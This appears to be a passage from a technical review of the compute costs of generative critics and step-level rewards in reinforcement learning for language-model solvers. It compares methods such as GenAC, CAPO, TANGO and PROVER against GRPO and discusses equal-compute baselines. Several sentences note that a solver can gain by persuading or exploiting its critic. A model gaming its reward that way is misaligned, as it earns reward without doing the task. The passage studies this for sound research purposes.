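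If the critic is fixed and the same size as the solver, separate critiques of the short solution add about 89 percent to the computation needed to train on it. CAPO's critic is about ten times the size of its 7-billion-parameter solver. If the solution and critique have the lengths in the table, one critique takes 5.5 times as much computation as training the solver on that solution, and four take 22 times as much. For the 1.5-billion-parameter solver, four take about 100 times as much. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the overhead and suggest calling the critic through an outside service, which reduces the local hardware needed but not the total computation.

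A critic that judges steps separately must also reread the solution. If it reads everything up to the current step each time, it reads the equivalent of (n + 1)/2 full solutions. That is about 3,000 tokens for the short solution and 340,000 for the long one, more than four times what the critic writes. Software can avoid most of this rereading by storing its computations for the text that successive prompts share. GenAC's compute estimate assumes that the critic processes each solution only once. If the critic processed every partial solution from the beginning, in both generation and training, GenAC's compute per update would rise from 2.1 to about 5.7 times that of PPO.

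Token counts also say little about waiting time. Separate critiques can run in parallel, while one long critique must appear token by token.

### Reported training costs

Preparing StepWiser's critic for the 7-billion-parameter model took about 19 days on eight A100 processors, or 152 processor-days. Labelling took about 14 of those days and training the critic took about 5. A trained critic can save as much computation as its preparation used if it replaces continuations during solver training. Under the token model, it would do so after judging about 1.5 times as many solutions as the researchers labelled, provided it did not need new labels as the solver changed.

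Shan and colleagues give the most detailed figures, which come from the formula above rather than from measured running times. The table includes VinePPO, an earlier method that estimates values by sampling continuations, here four from each segment.

| Method | Cost per update, relative to GRPO | Total operations per parameter, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| VC-PPO (discriminative critic) | 1.8 | 8.8 |
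| GenAC | 3.8 | 18.9 |
| VinePPO | 7.8 | 32.8 |

VinePPO's continuations contain almost 14 times as many tokens as GenAC's critiques, but VinePPO uses only 1.7 times as much compute in total. GenAC also trains on its critiques, while VinePPO discards its continuations after counting how many succeed.

Near the end of training, GenAC's critic writes about 33 analyses of a 4,000-token solution. Writing only ten would lower the compute per update from 3.8 to 2.4 times that of GRPO. Keeping all 33 but training the critic on about a third of them would lower it to 2.8 times. Shan and colleagues calculated these savings but did not test how the changes would affect accuracy.

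*RL Tango* reports updates, not hours or operations, but the same formula gives a rough estimate of the computation used. TANGO matched 200 GRPO updates after 60 solver updates and 60 critic updates, including the critic's warm-up. If critiques are as long as solutions and the computation for reading solutions is ignored, TANGO needed about two thirds of GRPO's computation, a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency instead of the reported 3.3-fold. The gain disappears if critiques are 1.9 times as long as solutions, or about 0.9 times as long when reading is included. In the paper's logarithm example, the critique is longer than the solution, so TANGO may have saved no computation.

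### Did the baselines get equal compute?

None of the main comparisons for these three systems gives the baseline equal compute. The TANGO and GenAC comparisons give it the same number of solver updates. With GenAC's total computation, GRPO could have run for about 900 updates instead of 200. Shan and colleagues argue that GenAC's better use of samples makes up for its extra computation, and that it keeps improving after the discriminative critic levels off. But they did not run GRPO for longer or with larger groups, so it is unclear whether GenAC would keep its 1.9-point lead at equal compute.

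Xie and colleagues trained CAPO and its baselines until they stopped improving. If the GRPO baseline had converged, more updates would not have helped it, but more rollouts per problem might have. Some of the critic's computation seems to have added little, since majority voting over four critiques did barely better than a single critique for the larger Qwen solver.

An equal token budget can reverse a result, as it did for the step rewards computed directly from continuations.

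### PROVER: judging one segment

A cheaper approach is to look closely at only part of a solution. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues introduced such a method, PROVER, for agents that act over many turns, in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). A language model compares a successful attempt with failed ones and selects up to four consecutive turns that may explain the difference. The solver then makes eight fresh attempts from the point before that segment and eight from the point after it. If v̂ is the share that succeed, tokens in the segment receive the advantage

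$$A = A_{\text{GRPO}} + \max(0, \; \hat{v}_{\text{after}} - \hat{v}_{\text{before}}).$$

The judge only chooses where to run the continuations, and outcomes determine the bonus, so the solver gains less by persuading the judge.

Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 solvers on household tasks in a text simulator (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and questions that require searching (SearchQA). One control gave GRPO as many extra rollouts as PROVER used. Another method, CriticSearch, used a critic's verdicts on individual actions directly. The table shows scores averaged across the three tasks.

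| Method | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra rollouts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER, random segment | – | 59.7 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Neither extra rollouts for GRPO nor continuations from random segments helped, so the judge's choice of segment appears to matter. The control did not compensate GRPO for the cost of the judge, which was only about $4 to $11 per 100 updates. A larger judge from the same family did worse than the small one used here. Each score averages three evaluation runs, which do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

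For the larger solver, PROVER increased the tokens generated per update by 2.4 percent on ALFWorld and 16.8 percent on SearchQA. The time per update rose more, by 10 and 62 percent. The overhead is small partly because PROVER acts only on groups where some attempts, but fewer than half, succeed. Token counts also depend on how the solver's behaviour changes. For example, CriticSearch, which adds no rollouts, used 4 percent fewer tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld.

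The small number of continuations makes the bonus noisy. If a segment has no effect and the solver succeeds half the time, the success rate still appears to rise in about 40 percent of tests. Because PROVER ignores apparent falls, such a segment receives an average bonus of about 0.1.

Meituan economises on timing instead, starting LongCat's checking phase only when the solver stops improving or seems stuck.

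### Replacing an expensive check

A critic can also save computation when the real test is slow. In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues trained solvers to propose changes to machine-learning programs. Testing a proposal means training and evaluating a model, so their critic first writes 16 critiques, each predicting whether the change will help. If at least 13 agree, their verdict determines the reward. Otherwise, the system runs the real test.

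Only 36.3 percent of proposals needed a real test, so a budget of 10,000 tests lasted for about 110 updates instead of 40. The 9-billion-parameter solver's average benchmark score was 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every proposal had a real test. For the 35-billion-parameter solver, the scores were 24.6 and 19.3.

Bai and colleagues note that their method reduced the number of tests but may not have saved time or total computation. Each avoided test required 16 / 0.637, or about 25, critiques, so the method saves computation only if a test takes more computation than 25 critiques. A test that involves training a model usually does, but sampling sixteen continuations from one step of the 768-token solution uses only about 6,100 tokens, compared with 12,500 for 25 critiques of 500 tokens each.

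The comparison also leaves out about 26,500 tested examples used to train the critics. Each solver run avoided roughly 18,000 tests, so a critic has to serve more than one run before it saves more tests than its training used. The critic also makes mistakes. On a benchmark of proposals, a similar agreement threshold sent about 70 percent of its errors to a real test and left the other 30 percent to become rewards.

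### Distilling a critic

Distillation reduces the compute needed for criticism by training a smaller model to reproduce a larger one's judgments. Bai and colleagues started with critiques from Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving it hints or the known outcome when its unaided predictions were wrong. They then trained a 9-billion-parameter critic to imitate these critiques. It predicted whether a change would help, hurt or make no difference with 55.6 percent accuracy, compared with 46.6 percent for Gemini. Reinforcement learning raised the critic's accuracy to 60.7 percent.

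This critic is smaller but still writes out its analyses. It also needed a fixed structure, comparing the two programs on each criterion in a set list. Without that structure, reinforcement learning shortened its analyses and accuracy fell from 54.6 to 40.3 percent. Shortening critiques can therefore remove the analysis that makes them useful.

A scorer that writes no reasoning would save more computation. A developer could run the written critic several times on a sample of solutions and train the scorer to predict the critic's average verdict on each step. The scorer could then judge every step in one pass over the solution. If the scorer were at most a quarter of the solver's size, this would take less than a twentieth of the computation needed to train the solver on a solution of that length.

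Such a scorer would probably be a worse reward than the written critic. In ScalePRM, a critic that gave only verdicts trained a weaker solver than a critic that also wrote reasons, and StepWiser's critics were less accurate without written reasoning. A developer could reduce this problem by sending uncertain steps back to the written critic, much as Bai and colleagues send uncertain cases to real tests.

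### When more rollouts are the better choice

Extra rollouts help most when the solver succeeds occasionally. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of G contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G. A developer could sample about 15 rollouts without critiques using the same resources as eight rollouts with separate critiques from a fixed critic of the solver's size. With the resources needed for a GenAC update with eight rollouts per problem, the developer could sample about 30 per problem using GRPO.

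| Chance that one rollout succeeds | At least one success in 8 | In 15 | In 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 34% | 54% | 79% |
| 30% | 94% | 99.5% | almost 100% |

In the middle row, more rollouts often turn a group that gives GRPO no learning signal into a useful one, and checking answers takes little compute and gives the solver no critic to exploit. In the top row, even 30 rollouts nearly always fail. Criticism can still provide a signal there, but the incentive to exploit the critic is also strongest.

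In the bottom row, most groups already contain both successes and failures. More rollouts mainly reduce noise, so written criticism is worth the extra compute only if it locates errors that the group comparison misses. It is more likely to be worthwhile in long solutions, where few rollouts share the same steps, and in agent tasks where each attempt is resource-intensive. PROVER's results fit that pattern, since rollouts aimed at a chosen segment helped while the same number of ordinary rollouts did not.
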